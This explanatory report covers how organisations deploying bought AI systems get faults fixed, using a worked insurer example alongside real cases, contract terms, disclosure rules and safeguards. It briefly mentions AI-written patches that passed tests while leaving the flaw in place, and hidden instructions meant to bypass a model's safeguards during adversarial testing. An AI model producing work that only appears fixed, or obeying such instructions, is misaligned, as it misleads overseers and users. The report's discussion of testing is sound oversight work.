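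An insurer without known answers could measure the same change by having staff read only the 650 letters on which the two versions disagree. Every letter is either urgent or routine, so one version must be right about each of these. The versions agree on the other 9,350 letters, so those cannot affect the difference in accuracy, though the insurer would need a labelled sample of them to estimate each version's accuracy.

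The insurer then applies the error rates to a year's letters.

| | Letters a year | Errors with 4.2 | Errors with 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 176,000 | 6.0%, or 10,560 | 7.5%, or 13,200 |
| **Badly scanned** | 24,000 | 11.0%, or 2,640 | 8.3%, or 1,992 |
| **Total** | 200,000 | 13,200 | 15,192 |

The correction prevents about 650 errors on bad scans and causes 2,640 on clean letters, so total errors rise from 13,200 to about 15,190 a year. A retest should therefore cover the ordinary cases that make up most of the work as well as the reported fault. It needs enough ordinary cases to detect a small drop in accuracy, because a small drop across many letters can add more errors than a large improvement on a few removes.

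The retest should also cover groups whose results an overall figure can hide, such as handwritten letters or letters in Polish. The insurer should count the two kinds of error separately. If 4.3 made more errors in total but put far fewer urgent letters in the routine pile, it might still be the better system.

The insurer could use both versions. If it sends clean letters to 4.2 and bad scans to 4.3, it can expect 10,560 + 1,992 = 12,552 errors a year, fewer than with either version alone. It already separates bad scans for staff to read, so it could use the same method to send them to 4.3. But the provider would have to keep both versions running, and it may agree to do that for only a few months.

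The loss on clean letters is a new material finding by the insurer's own threshold. The insurer should report it separately, with examples of clean letters that only 4.3 misclassifies. It should do so before the provider releases 4.3 more widely, because a customer that receives only clean letters would gain nothing from the new version and get more errors.

### Evidence that reports lead to repair

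Few studies have followed an AI fault from report to repair, and one of the clearest examples involved public criticism. In 2017 the Gender Shades study tested face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, and found that they identified gender much less accurately for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 with the company names left out, and published them with the names in February 2018.

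Buolamwini and Raji (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Unlike the invented letter classifier, these products improved for the worst-served group without getting worse overall.

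The researchers also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out. Those products misidentified 31.4% and 22.5% of the darker-skinned women, more than any of the three criticised products did by then. This suggests that the criticism helped, but the researchers had no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, so they could not tell how much those two had improved without being named. A private report from one customer also puts much less pressure on a company than a newspaper article naming it alongside its competitors.

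The follow-up also shows why a deployer should run its own retest. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Buolamwini and Raji measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers that its system gave with more than 99% confidence.

Epic's sepsis model is closer to the deployer's situation because a customer did the testing. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the original model on nearly 40,000 stays at the university's hospital. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it. Guessing would score 50%. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model scored 63%, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%. When the model raised an alert, the patient had sepsis only 12% of the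 time. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* adds that the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and that Epic disputed the findings.

Epic's 2022 revision used a different definition of sepsis. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when the company developed its first model. The criticism may have prompted the revision, but Epic might have adopted the new definition anyway.

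Wong and colleagues compared the old and new models on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, and the new one did better in all of them. Its area under the curve ranged from 82% to 92%, against 65% to 84% for the old one. With each model set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, against 7% to 14% for the old, so most of the new model's alerts were still false. To catch 60% of cases, hospitals had to set the alert at scores ranging from 14 to 37, so a retest at one hospital is little help in choosing the setting at another. The study did not examine whether fewer patients died.

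In 2025 Anthropic acted on ordinary user complaints about faults in Claude, though slowly. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. On 29 August a routine change to how it spread requests across servers made one fault much worse. Complaints rose sharply, but the company did not immediately connect the rise to the change. This account comes from Anthropic itself and covers faults that it had fixed. Providers have little reason to publish similar accounts of reports they ignored, so such accounts cannot show how often reports succeed.

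### When findings outrun repairs

AI can now find flaws faster than people can check and repair them. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, uses its models to find security flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a count by the security firm VulnCheck, which found that by early November Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger had gained 4,613 entries since early September, but only 15 fixes.

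These figures probably make the repair record look worse than it is. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches, almost three times VulnCheck's number, and many of the reports were only weeks old. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, concludes that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures, and notes that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. A commercial AI provider with paid engineers may be more like Palo Alto than like a small open-source project. Still, on either count, most of the flaws reported to open-source maintainers had no known patch.

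Part of the delay comes from checking whether the findings are real. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, about 6,000 of which had been reviewed by people. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from the project. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity.

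A deployer that uses AI to find 300 weaknesses in a bought system could overwhelm the provider in the same way. The deployer should merge findings that seem to share a cause and send the material ones first.

### How software flaws differ from model weaknesses

A flaw in ordinary software is usually in a specific part of the code. For example, a program may not check the length of a file name, which lets an attacker overwrite part of its memory. A maintainer adds the missing check and tries the attack again. If the repair is correct, that attack will fail every time.

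If a model misreads faint dates, the provider can retrain it or build safeguards around it, but there is no missing line of code to add. Even a successful fix usually reduces the errors without eliminating them, so two people can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the model is fixed. The insurer avoids part of this disagreement by applying the threshold it set before the first test.

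Software repairs can go wrong too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had two leading AI models of mid-2026 write patches for six serious flaws. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Few patches succeeded. Some passed the tests but left the cause in place, and others subtly changed the program's behavior. Engineers can read a software patch to see what it changes, but they can't learn much about a retrained model by reading its parameters, so the deployer depends even more on testing.

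### Why disclosure deadlines suit software better

People who find software flaws often give the vendor a deadline, after which they will publish the details whether or not a patch exists. The deadline gives the vendor a reason to act and limits how long users remain unaware of a danger that criminals may find on their own.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets such deadlines for software flaws that the company reports to others. The current limit is 90 days. For reports made from 1 January 2027, it will be 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. If a maintainer has not replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally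 waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

These rules assume that a vendor can produce a patch within weeks and that users are safe once they install it, which is not reliably true for a model. Retraining may take longer than 30 days, and a provider in a hurry may release an update that repairs the reported fault but causes a bigger one. If the weakness allows an attack, publishing the method may remain dangerous after the correction, because a slightly different version of the attack may still work.

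Waiting 90 days to warn other customers about an ordinary accuracy fault, such as misreading crooked letters, would do more harm than good, because few criminals can profit from knowing about such a fault.

Deadlines work better for models when each step has its own. A provider can acknowledge a report within three days and, within a week or two, advise customers to have staff read poor scans, even if retraining takes until spring. The insurer therefore asked in its report for an explanation, rather than a correction, by 7 December.

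## How and why providers restrict information

The provider of the letter reader reproduced the fault, traced it to the model and offered a new version within three weeks of the report. A deployer can easily get less help, because its provider may refuse access to the model, change the system without notice, limit what customers test or publish, or not tell them about problems other customers have reported. Each restriction blocks a different step in getting from a test result to a correction.

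### What the standard terms allow

Large developers sell access to their models on standard terms, and the table covers those of three companies. Anthropic's entry comes from its *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026. OpenAI's listed clauses are from its standard agreement of May 2025, and it kept them in a version for US government customers approved in April 2026. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes its promise about customer content in its customer agreement. Its benchmark clause is in its service terms, which ConductAtlas, a site that tracks online terms, has copied.

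| Company | What it forbids | What it allows or promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reverse engineering or duplicating the service; using it to build a competing product | The customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose; no training on the customer's inputs and outputs |
| OpenAI | Reverse engineering; getting around usage limits or safety measures; public statements about the relationship without permission | Notice of updates that materially reduce functionality; a copy of the latest security audit once a year |
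| AWS | Disclosing a benchmark without the information needed to repeat it | Running benchmarks; keeping customers' content from third parties |

None of these clauses stops a customer from running its own letters through the service and counting the errors. Anthropic and OpenAI both make the customer responsible for evaluating outputs, which it can hardly do without testing. But an insurer that buys a finished product from a software company has to follow that company's contract, which may be stricter.

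### No access to the model

Lack of access mainly prevents customers from finding the cause of a problem. The insurer could trace most of the loss to version 4.2, but only the provider could confirm that the model was at fault.

A ban on reverse engineering can make this worse. Google's cloud terms for US government customers forbid it, along with attempts to extract source code. OpenAI defines reverse engineering broadly to include model extraction (sending a model many inputs and using the answers to build a copy) and any other attempt to discover the service's underlying components.

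Blurring a letter in ten steps to see when the answer changes should not count as reverse engineering under this definition. Trying to identify which developer's model a software company's product uses might count if that company's contract has a similar clause, even when the insurer only wants to know where to send its report, so it is safer to ask.

Full access to a model would be of limited help to insurers. Few could find a fault among billions of parameters, and those that did might be unable to fix it. FWD Group said in the IAIS consultation that insurers cannot alter many pre-trained models. For diagnosis, an insurer would gain more from a list of what changed, the provider's own test results on poor scans, and a chance to run the previous version.

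### Changes without notice

Unannounced changes make it hard to reproduce a fault. Suppose the provider had quietly adjusted version 4.2 two days after the insurer sent its report. The engineer who then submitted the 18 failing letters might have seen them all succeed and closed the ticket. Neither side would have known whether the change had fixed the fault or only made slightly different letters fail instead.

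OpenAI promises to notify customers only if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". That wording fits a discontinued feature better than a model that keeps all its features but makes more mistakes on some inputs. The errors on bad scans barely changed the letter reader's overall accuracy, so a provider could honestly believe it had nothing to announce.

After such a notice, the customer has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement. If the letter reader's provider had used this clause and sent a notice on 19 October, when version 4.2 went into use, the insurer would have had about a week to decide, but the insurer did not finish its tests and send its report until 23 November.

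Anthropic's main terms have rules on when new prices and terms take effect, but none on notice of changes to a model. Developers commonly let customers choose a fixed, dated version, which removes much of the problem for customers that buy directly. Faults in the infrastructure around a model can still worsen its answers, as they did with Claude in 2025. When a customer buys through a software company, that company chooses the version and may not tell the customer when it switches.

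### Limits on tests and warnings

OpenAI's restrictions affect two of the nine tests on the IAIS list. Stress testing may violate the ban on disrupting the service or getting around its usage limits. Adversarial testing with blank pages or impossible dates is unlikely to violate the restrictions, but a hidden instruction designed to defeat OpenAI's safeguards could violate the ban on bypassing them. An insurer that wants to test for such attacks should get written permission first.

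The AWS clause on benchmarks is more permissive, but a customer that runs or discloses a benchmark must give AWS all the information needed to replicate it, and must include the same information in anything it discloses to others. The clause covers any comparative test or evaluation, so the insurer's test of 1,000 letters would probably count.

This is a fair rule for a software company that advertises its product as faster than Amazon's, because it lets AWS check the comparison. Replicating the insurer's test, however, would require claimants' real letters. Read literally, the clause would also require the insurer to hand over the 700 pairs it held back for the retest. The insurer could offer substitute letters and prepare new pairs for the retest, but it would be wise to agree on this with AWS beforehand.

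Restrictions on publication can stop a customer from warning others. Under OpenAI's agreement, neither side may make a public statement about its relationship with the other without written permission. If an insurer announced that the OpenAI model it uses to sort letters misreads dates, it would reveal that relationship. A private message to three other insurers is probably not a public statement. The agreement also includes OpenAI's separate policy on sharing and publication.

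In their confidentiality clauses, Anthropic and OpenAI both treat a customer's inputs and outputs as the customer's own confidential information. The insurer therefore takes less legal risk by sharing its own measurements than by sharing what the provider told it. It could probably warn others that version 4.2 loses 5 percentage points on bad scans, but not reveal that the provider had admitted switching to a cheaper model.

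### Silence about other customers' reports

A deployer that isn't told whether other customers have the same fault cannot judge how widespread it is, and will find it harder to identify the cause. If a dozen companies with different scanners report the same misread dates, the insurer's own image compression is probably not the cause. If no other customer has the problem, the insurer should check its own equipment again.

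A deployer may not learn what happened to its report. Anthropic may use a customer's feedback "without obligation to Customer", and its main terms do not require it to reply.

Customers often cannot get the missing information from each other. The OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025) lists concerns that small banks had raised in informal conversations, including that non-disclosure agreements impede the flow of information about core providers' prices, services and contract terms. If providers of AI systems use similar agreements, several banks could find the same fault and each assume that it was the only one affected.

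The deployer can cause the same problem by accident. If the insurer marks its whole report confidential, a cautious provider may decide it cannot use the report to warn anyone. The insurer should say in the report that the provider may describe the fault to other customers without naming the insurer.

### Bargaining power

A deployer could try to negotiate better terms, but small deployers have little bargaining power. The OCC cites a survey in which the three largest core providers served more than 70% of American depository institutions in 2022, and the largest served 42%. Switching is expensive, and PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) observes that an exit strategy is of little use to a bank that cannot leave its vendor. Some banks also told the OCC that they face limits and fees on using their own data, which may make it hard even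 to assemble past cases for a test.

This evidence mainly concerns core banking systems, and several banks praised their providers. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026) addresses AI more directly. The association wrote it with three other groups, including the Independent Community Bankers of America, after a private discussion among banks, technology companies and current and former regulators. It reports that banks often lack the bargaining power to get the information, audit rights or contract terms they want from dominant providers, particularly in cloud computing and AI infrastructure.

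The groups want examiners to stop criticising banks for failing to obtain information that is "not commercially available", so they have an interest in stressing how hard it is to get. But insurers on other continents made similar complaints in the IAIS consultation. Japan's general insurers said that information from generative AI developers is hard to obtain or to write into contracts. Australia's insurers warned that suppliers may sell to other customers instead if insurers ask for too much. The Australian warning is most plausible for a large technology company that earns little of its revenue from insurance, and least plausible for a company that sells only claims software, because it depends on insurers.

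Even a very large customer may not get all the terms it wants. Compared with OpenAI's standard agreement of May 2025, the US government's version adds a refund if OpenAI discontinues a service and removes the customer's duty to cover certain claims against OpenAI. Some of the differences reflect the special rules of government contracting. But the clause on notice of updates has the same trigger and five-day window in both versions, and neither guarantees that OpenAI will correct defects.

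Some gaps in what providers disclose come from inexperience rather than refusal. Banks told the Consumer Bankers Association that newer and smaller technology companies often do not know what regulators expect a bank to ask. Such a provider may answer a request for test results badly because it has never produced them in the form requested.

The association also found that guidance gives banks leverage. A bank that wants a document from a provider can cite the passage in the 2023 guidance where regulators tell it to ask. One participant thought the decision to leave generative AI out of the new model risk guidance could weaken banks' oversight of third parties. An insurer can cite paragraph 58 of the IAIS paper to its provider, but the wording "could be shared" is too soft to give the insurer much leverage.

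### The providers' reasons

Providers have a strong reason to withhold some information to protect their trade secrets. A competitor that obtained a model's parameters could run the model without paying to train it, and one that learned details of the training data could save years of work. In the US and the EU, trade secret law generally allows people to learn a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully, unless they have agreed not to. This helps explain why providers ban reverse engineering in their contracts.

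Most of what a deployer needs is less sensitive. When the insurer asks what changed in version 4.2, the provider could answer "we replaced the model but not the image processing" without helping a competitor much. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle when the answer is in the training data, as it might be for the health insurer whose pricing system overcharged women with maternity records. Even then, the provider could search the data on the insurer's behalf and report what it found.

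Actuaries who responded to the IAIS proposed that providers disclose information under a confidentiality agreement. This would answer much of the objection, because a company normally keeps trade secret protection when it shares a secret with someone who has promised not to pass it on. Such an agreement works well for finding the cause of a problem, but it could make warning others harder, since an insurer might learn exactly which model misreads dates and then be unable to tell anyone. The agreement would therefore need an exception for warnings.

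Security is a strong reason for providers to withhold the details of an attack that still works, but it does not justify hiding the attack's existence from customers, who cannot protect themselves from something they do not know about. It is a weak reason to keep an ordinary fault secret, such as misreading crooked letters.

Privacy is a reason to withhold other customers' letters, and often their names. AWS promises not to disclose customers' content to third parties, and the insurer would want the same promise for its own claimants. But the number of customers who have reported a fault is not their content, so a provider could say that 11 customers on version 4.2 have the same problem without naming them. In a very small market, such as a country where only two insurers use the product, even a number can identify someone. The provider could then say only that the fault affects more than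 one customer.

Staff time is a better reason for refusing individual answers than for withholding information. If 500 customers each ask a provider to explain the same update, and each answer takes three hours, the work takes 1,500 hours, most of a year for one employee. A single notice to all 500 might take a day. The same reasoning applies to the common standards and certification that the bank groups support, because one set of documents could satisfy many buyers.

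Providers also receive reports that blame the model for a fault in the customer's own software. The insurer's document retrieval and image compression were both plausible causes at first. A provider may reasonably ask for the settings, the examples and the checks already done before it assigns an engineer. It should not withhold a list of its own changes because of the same doubt, since the insurer needs that list to find out whether its own software is at fault.

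Providers may also withhold information because they fear lawsuits and lost sales, though they are less likely to give this as a reason. A written admission that a system misclassifies urgent letters could become evidence in court and could worry other buyers. Anthropic and OpenAI both generally limit their liability to a customer to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but an injured claimant has not signed those terms. These concerns may explain some silence, but they do not justify leaving a known danger in place.

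### What the deployer has to keep to itself

Deployers also withhold information, sometimes because they must. The insurer sent substitutes for its claims letters because the letters contain personal data. OpenAI forbids customers to process identifiable medical information protected by US health privacy law unless they have signed a separate healthcare addendum. A US health insurer without one would break the agreement just by testing the system on real medical claims.

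Deployers also cannot pass on what a provider tells them in confidence. OpenAI, for example, treats the security audits it gives customers as its own confidential information. An insurer could use such an audit in its own assessment but could not send it to an industry group. The insurer's lawyers may also hesitate to share an internal analysis of a fault, because legal advice can lose its protection in court when it is shared with an outsider. Keeping the test results in a separate document from the legal advice avoids most of this problem.

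In the US, examiners' conclusions about a bank are also generally *confidential supervisory information*, which belongs to the examiners' agency and which the bank may share only in narrow circumstances. If an examiner notices that a vendor's credit model underestimates defaults among self-employed borrowers, the bank may be unable to forward the examiner's letter to the vendor. It can normally run its own test and report that result without mentioning the examination. For the same reason, examiners who find the same fault at six banks usually cannot tell a seventh bank about the other six.

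### A US rule against silencing users

Some contracts for electronic health record software stopped hospitals and doctors from discussing its problems. Congress addressed this in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under the Act, a developer that wants federal certification for its software may not restrict communication about subjects such as the software's usability, its security, its ability to exchange data with other systems, and users' experiences with it.

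The US health department set out detailed rules for this in 2020. They gave the strongest protection to reports to government agencies, accreditation bodies and patient safety organisations about hazards and other unsafe conditions. Developers could still restrict communication about parts of the software that users do not see, and could protect their intellectual property within limits. A hospital could therefore describe how often an alert had missed sick patients, while the developer could keep the alert's algorithm secret.

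This division suits robustness findings because a deployer's evidence is mostly inputs and outputs. If a similar rule applied to insurance software, the insurer could publish its results on bad scans even if its contract forbade it. But the health rule applies only to developers in the federal certification programme, and although it protects the person who speaks, it does not require the developer to respond or correct anything.

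In December 2025 the department proposed to cut back the certification programme substantially, so a hospital should check the current rules before relying on the details. The department cannot repeal the basic prohibition by itself, because Congress wrote it into the Act.

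## Contract terms and safeguards when information or a fix is missing

Insurers generally have no equivalent of the Cures Act, so what they can expect from a provider depends mainly on the contract. An insurer has the most influence before it signs or when it is deciding whether to renew. If the contract lacks a term the insurer needs, the insurer has to compensate with its own safeguards, such as extra staff or limits on what the system may do.

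### What four organisations suggest

In paragraph 50, the IAIS lists five provisions that insurers can consider for contracts with AI providers. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (consultation text, June 2026) covers similar topics for all financial institutions, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) does the same for American health care. The council is a coalition of hospitals, health insurers, and medical and technology companies.

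*Building AI for the Financial Sector*, from the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), makes eight requests of vendors rather than their customers. AFME compiled the requests with several global banks.

| Subject | IAIS | FSB | Health Sector Coordinating Council | AFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Model architecture and training data sources | Information rights; where the provider processes data | Training data, possible biases and dependencies | Model architecture, use of customer data, AI in the supply chain |
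| Checks | Regular independent audits | Access and audit rights | Vendor's test documents; joint validation | No request |
| Changes | Defined process for updates and retraining | Notice of changes | Advance notice; new validation after updates | Early notice; AI features released separately |
| Performance | Service levels for monitoring | Monitoring | Performance standards | No request |
| Stopping or leaving | Exit plan, outside the list of provisions | Termination and continuity terms | Return to an earlier model; end-of-life plan | A switch to turn AI features off |

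The IAIS, FSB and AFME lists do not set a time limit for correcting a fault that a customer reports. The IAIS provisions on monitoring and updates come closest, but a provider could satisfy both by measuring a loss of accuracy every month and repairing it whenever it chose. Paragraph 58 recommends sharing findings so that corrections follow promptly, but an insurer that copied the five provisions into its contract would still have no right to a prompt correction.

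The separate releases AFME requests would also help with corrections. Banks have to assess the risks of every new AI feature, however minor, before they accept a release. If a provider ships a correction together with a new chatbot, the bank may have to leave the fault in place until it has assessed the chatbot.

### Six clauses for getting a fault fixed

An insurer that mainly wants its findings to lead to repairs needs only a few clauses. In plain words, they might say:

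1. **Contact.** The provider names a technical contact for fault reports and a deputy, and tells the customer when either changes.
2. **Response and repair.** If a fault could cause harm that nobody can undo, the provider replies within one working day and offers a workaround within three. For other faults above the customer's agreed threshold, the limits are three days and ten. In both cases the provider gives a dated plan for a lasting correction within 30 days.
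3. **Notice of changes.** The provider gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model, the instructions to the model or the image processing. It can make urgent security repairs at once but must report them the same day.
4. **Old versions.** The provider offers each new version for testing before release. It keeps the previous one available for 60 days afterwards, or until the customer has retested a reported fault, up to a limit of 120 days.
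5. **Testing and warning.** The customer may test the system with its own inputs, and with hostile ones at agreed times. It may tell supervisors and other customers that a fault exists and how to protect against it, but not how to carry out an attack that still works.
6. **Leaving.** If the provider misses a repair date for a fault above the threshold, the customer may leave without penalty and take its data and logs in a usable format. The provider keeps the service running for up to six months while the customer moves.

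Naming a contact takes the provider almost no effort, so any customer should be able to get one. Reply times are also realistic to ask for, since large developers already aim to acknowledge security reports within three business days.

Repair times are harder to negotiate. The provider needs engineers on call, and if it relies on another company's model, it cannot promise what that company will do. The second clause therefore requires a workaround and a plan rather than a retrained model by a fixed date. A small insurer might get this from a company that sells only claims software, but probably not from a large developer. The provider will also worry that customers will call every fault severe, so the contract should set a numerical threshold for severity, such as 500 extra errors a year.

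Giving notice of changes may delay a provider's releases, but the provider can send every customer the same notice. The trade publication Fintech News Singapore expects most vendors to accept a clause on notice of material changes, though it gives no figures. Limiting the clause to "material" changes could defeat its purpose, because the letter reader's provider could have called the switch to version 4.2 immaterial. The third clause therefore names the parts of the system whose replacement requires notice.

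Keeping an old version available takes computing power and some maintenance. The extra burden is modest if many customers are moving at the same time, because the provider has to run both versions anyway. A small customer can therefore hope for a few more weeks of access to the old version, but is unlikely to get a private copy for a year. The provider also can't promise more time than its own supplier allows.

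Permission for ordinary testing should be easy to get because testing has little effect on the provider beyond the extra load. Permission to warn others is harder to get because a warning can cost the provider sales. A small insurer can expect to win the right to inform its supervisor, but may have to let the provider warn other customers itself, by a set deadline. The right to leave early costs the provider revenue, so small customers will more often get the return of their data and a short contract, which lets them leave at the next renewal.

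GFIA argues that fewer providers accept terms that insurers have to demand but other financial institutions do not need. If a small insurer can win only two of the harder clauses, notice of changes and access to old versions are probably the best choice, because they let it find and avoid a fault without waiting for the provider to investigate.

In the claims-letter example, version 4.2 was in use for five weeks before the insurer reported the fault. During that time bad scanning caused about 160 misclassifications. With 30 days' notice and early access, the insurer could have run its 1,000 pairs in September and stayed on version 4.1 until it had studied the results.

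### Disclosures, certificates and indemnities

A provider that will not accept such clauses may offer other reassurance, such as a standard disclosure document. The Monetary Authority of Singapore leads Project MindForge, in which 24 banks, insurers, technology companies and other organisations worked out how to manage AI risks. Their handbook includes a disclosure template called an AI Card. According to Fintech News Singapore, a provider uses it to describe the model, its intended use, technical limitations and training data, and how customers can monitor it.

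A completed card saves work on both sides, because a provider can answer the same questions once for many customers. If the letter reader's card had listed poor images as a limitation, the insurer would have known to test the reader on them before buying. But a card contains only what the provider knows and is willing to disclose, and providers tend to decline requests for details such as those of training data. A card written for version 4.1 would also have been out of date once version 4.2 went into use, so the insurer should ask for a new one with each version.

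The FSB also notes that such cards may describe how a model works and what it can do without explaining how a financial institution can safely fit it into its own systems. It suggests that institutions, authorities and providers develop cards specifically for finance.

A company must pass a third-party audit to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The FSB says such certificates provide assurance about the provider's governance. An auditor might confirm that the company has a procedure for handling complaints and follows it. Following the procedure makes a good response to a fault report more likely, but the auditor's confirmation does not show whether the model can read a faint date. A customer can also ask for an outside expert to verify something the provider will not show it directly, such as whether a particular safeguard exists.

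An *indemnity* is a promise to cover specified losses. A provider that will not reveal its training data may instead promise to pay the costs if somebody sues the customer for copyright infringement. Fintech News Singapore points out that an indemnity takes effect only after the harm, and that money cannot repair some damage, such as a loss of customers' trust. An indemnity can still make a provider more careful.

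An indemnity may also cover less than the customer loses. Suppose the insurer pays €60,000 a year for the letter reader, and the contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees. If 5% of the 1,680 letters misclassified each year each led to compensation of €1,000, the insurer would owe €84,000, which is €24,000 more than the limit. An indemnity that covers only copyright claims would not cover any of this compensation.

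A *warranty* is more useful for robustness because it can commit the provider to a result, such as at least 90% accuracy on an agreed set of poor scans. If the system falls short, the customer can claim money or, if the contract allows, leave. This gives the provider an incentive to repair the fault, although it may prefer to pay instead.

Cards, certificates and indemnities can help a deployer choose a provider or recover a loss, but they do not oblige anyone to diagnose and fix the letter reader's failures. The deployer should therefore decide beforehand which missing information they can replace. Fintech News Singapore suggests a one-page policy that lists the information a company requires, the substitutes it will accept and the people who must approve a purchase when information is missing. For the letter reader, the insurer might accept an outside audit instead of details about training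 data, but no substitute for its own test on poor scans.

### Safeguards while a fix is pending

The FSB recommends *compensating controls* when an institution cannot get enough information or assurance from a provider. It calls them "sub-optimal", since they reduce a risk without removing its cause. These controls include testing the system more before deployment, limiting it at first to less important and less risky uses, and having humans oversee it more closely. If no control reduces the risk to an acceptable level, the institution may decide not to use the system. DIGIT reports that the FSB added considerations on third-party risks to the final version in October.

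The FSB describes a large insurance company that used these controls for a language model it bought for its claims department. The vendor admitted that it did not fully understand how the model reached its answers. The company gave the model to only some of its claims adjusters, trained them in the model's limits and told them how to word their requests. A qualified person had to check every output before use, and no output went directly to customers. The company connected the model to its own insurance documents to reduce false statements. It planned to expand the system only after further tests, including tests of whether the answers stayed stable.

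The same controls suit a known fault awaiting repair, but testing then has a different purpose. An institution that lacks information tests to learn whether a problem exists. The insurer with the letter reader already knows that bad scans cause errors, and confirming this again will not protect anybody. It needs further tests mainly to check that its other safeguards work.

Restricting the system is a better first step. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's scale of safety impact helps choose suitable tasks. In low-impact uses, people easily notice and correct errors. In medium-impact uses, people review all the outputs and keep full control. High-impact uses include triage systems and fraud detection that automatically denies claims. The letter reader is closer to high than medium impact, because a letter it wrongly marks as routine may go unread for weeks. The insurer can reduce the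 impact by letting the system sort only clean scans and having staff read the poor ones.

At 250 working days a year, the 24,000 poor scans come to 96 a day. Staff would need almost five hours a day to read them at three minutes each. Reading all 200,000 letters would take 40 hours a day, or about five full-time employees. This difference in workload is a strong reason to restrict the system before switching it off completely, as long as the restriction works.

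The insurer also needs a reliable way to identify poor scans. Its scanning software can measure the sharpness and contrast of each image, but it will miss some poor scans. If it catches 70% of them, the other 30% still go to the system. Based on the top of the range in the first test, bad scanning causes at most about 1,640 extra errors a year, and 30% of that is 492. This is just below the insurer's threshold of 500, so a filter that catches 70% is barely good enough.

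The calculation assumes that staff make no more mistakes on poor scans than the system makes on clean copies, and that the missed letters are as hard to read as the others. The missed letters are probably a little easier to read, because the filter looks for blur. The insurer can check both assumptions by having a second person read a sample.

Closer human review works only if reviewers can form their own view. People who see the system's answer first tend to accept it, particularly when they are busy. Staff should therefore classify a poor scan before they see the system's answer.

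Automatic checks can be useful too, unless they share the system's weakness. The FSB describes a lender that ran a new machine-learning model alongside its older one and compared the results. The insurer could similarly search each letter marked as routine for words such as "hospital" or "homeless". This would catch some mistakes on clean letters but few on bad scans, because the search software has to read the same faint words.

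The insurer's staff can keep reading the poor scans until 18 December. Version 4.3 arrives on 14 December but is worse than version 4.2 on clean letters. If the contract guarantees continued access to 4.2, the insurer can use it for clean letters and send only the poor scans to 4.3. Without that guarantee, the insurer depends on the provider's goodwill and may have to hire temporary staff over Christmas.

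### When to suspend the system and when to bring it back

The insurer should set the conditions for suspending the system in advance, while nobody is under pressure to keep it running. The IAIS suggestion of kill switches also refers to conditions specified beforehand. The FSB's final report applies a similar principle to AI agents. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval.

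For the letter reader, any of these four events could trigger a suspension:

- Staff can no longer read all the poor scans within one working day.
- In a weekly sample of 200 clean letters, the system gets 20 or more wrong.
- The insurer's fixed set of test letters suddenly produces different answers, although the provider has announced no change.
- Somebody appears to be fading dates or hiding instructions on purpose.

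The limit of 20 errors balances false alarms against missed problems. At the normal error rate of 6%, the insurer expects 12 errors in 200 letters. Chance alone will produce 20 or more in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the error rate doubles to 12%, the sample will reach the limit in about five of every six weeks. A limit of 15 would detect a doubling more reliably but would cause a false alarm every few weeks. Reading the sample takes about ten hours a week.

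Staff should also be able to stop the system after a single case, because the average can obscure one disastrous error. If the system marks a clean, plainly worded request for emergency accommodation as routine, the insurer has reason to suspend it until someone finds out why. If the system is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, the Act will add its own conditions for suspension.

Somebody on duty needs the authority and the means to suspend the system without calling a meeting. AFME asks vendors for a switch that turns AI features on or off for particular users or groups. The insurer could then stop the letter reader in one claims team and leave it running in another. The IAIS also advises insurers to test their contingency plans regularly, including a move to manual work. A rehearsal would show whether the insurer can find five people to sort letters at short notice.

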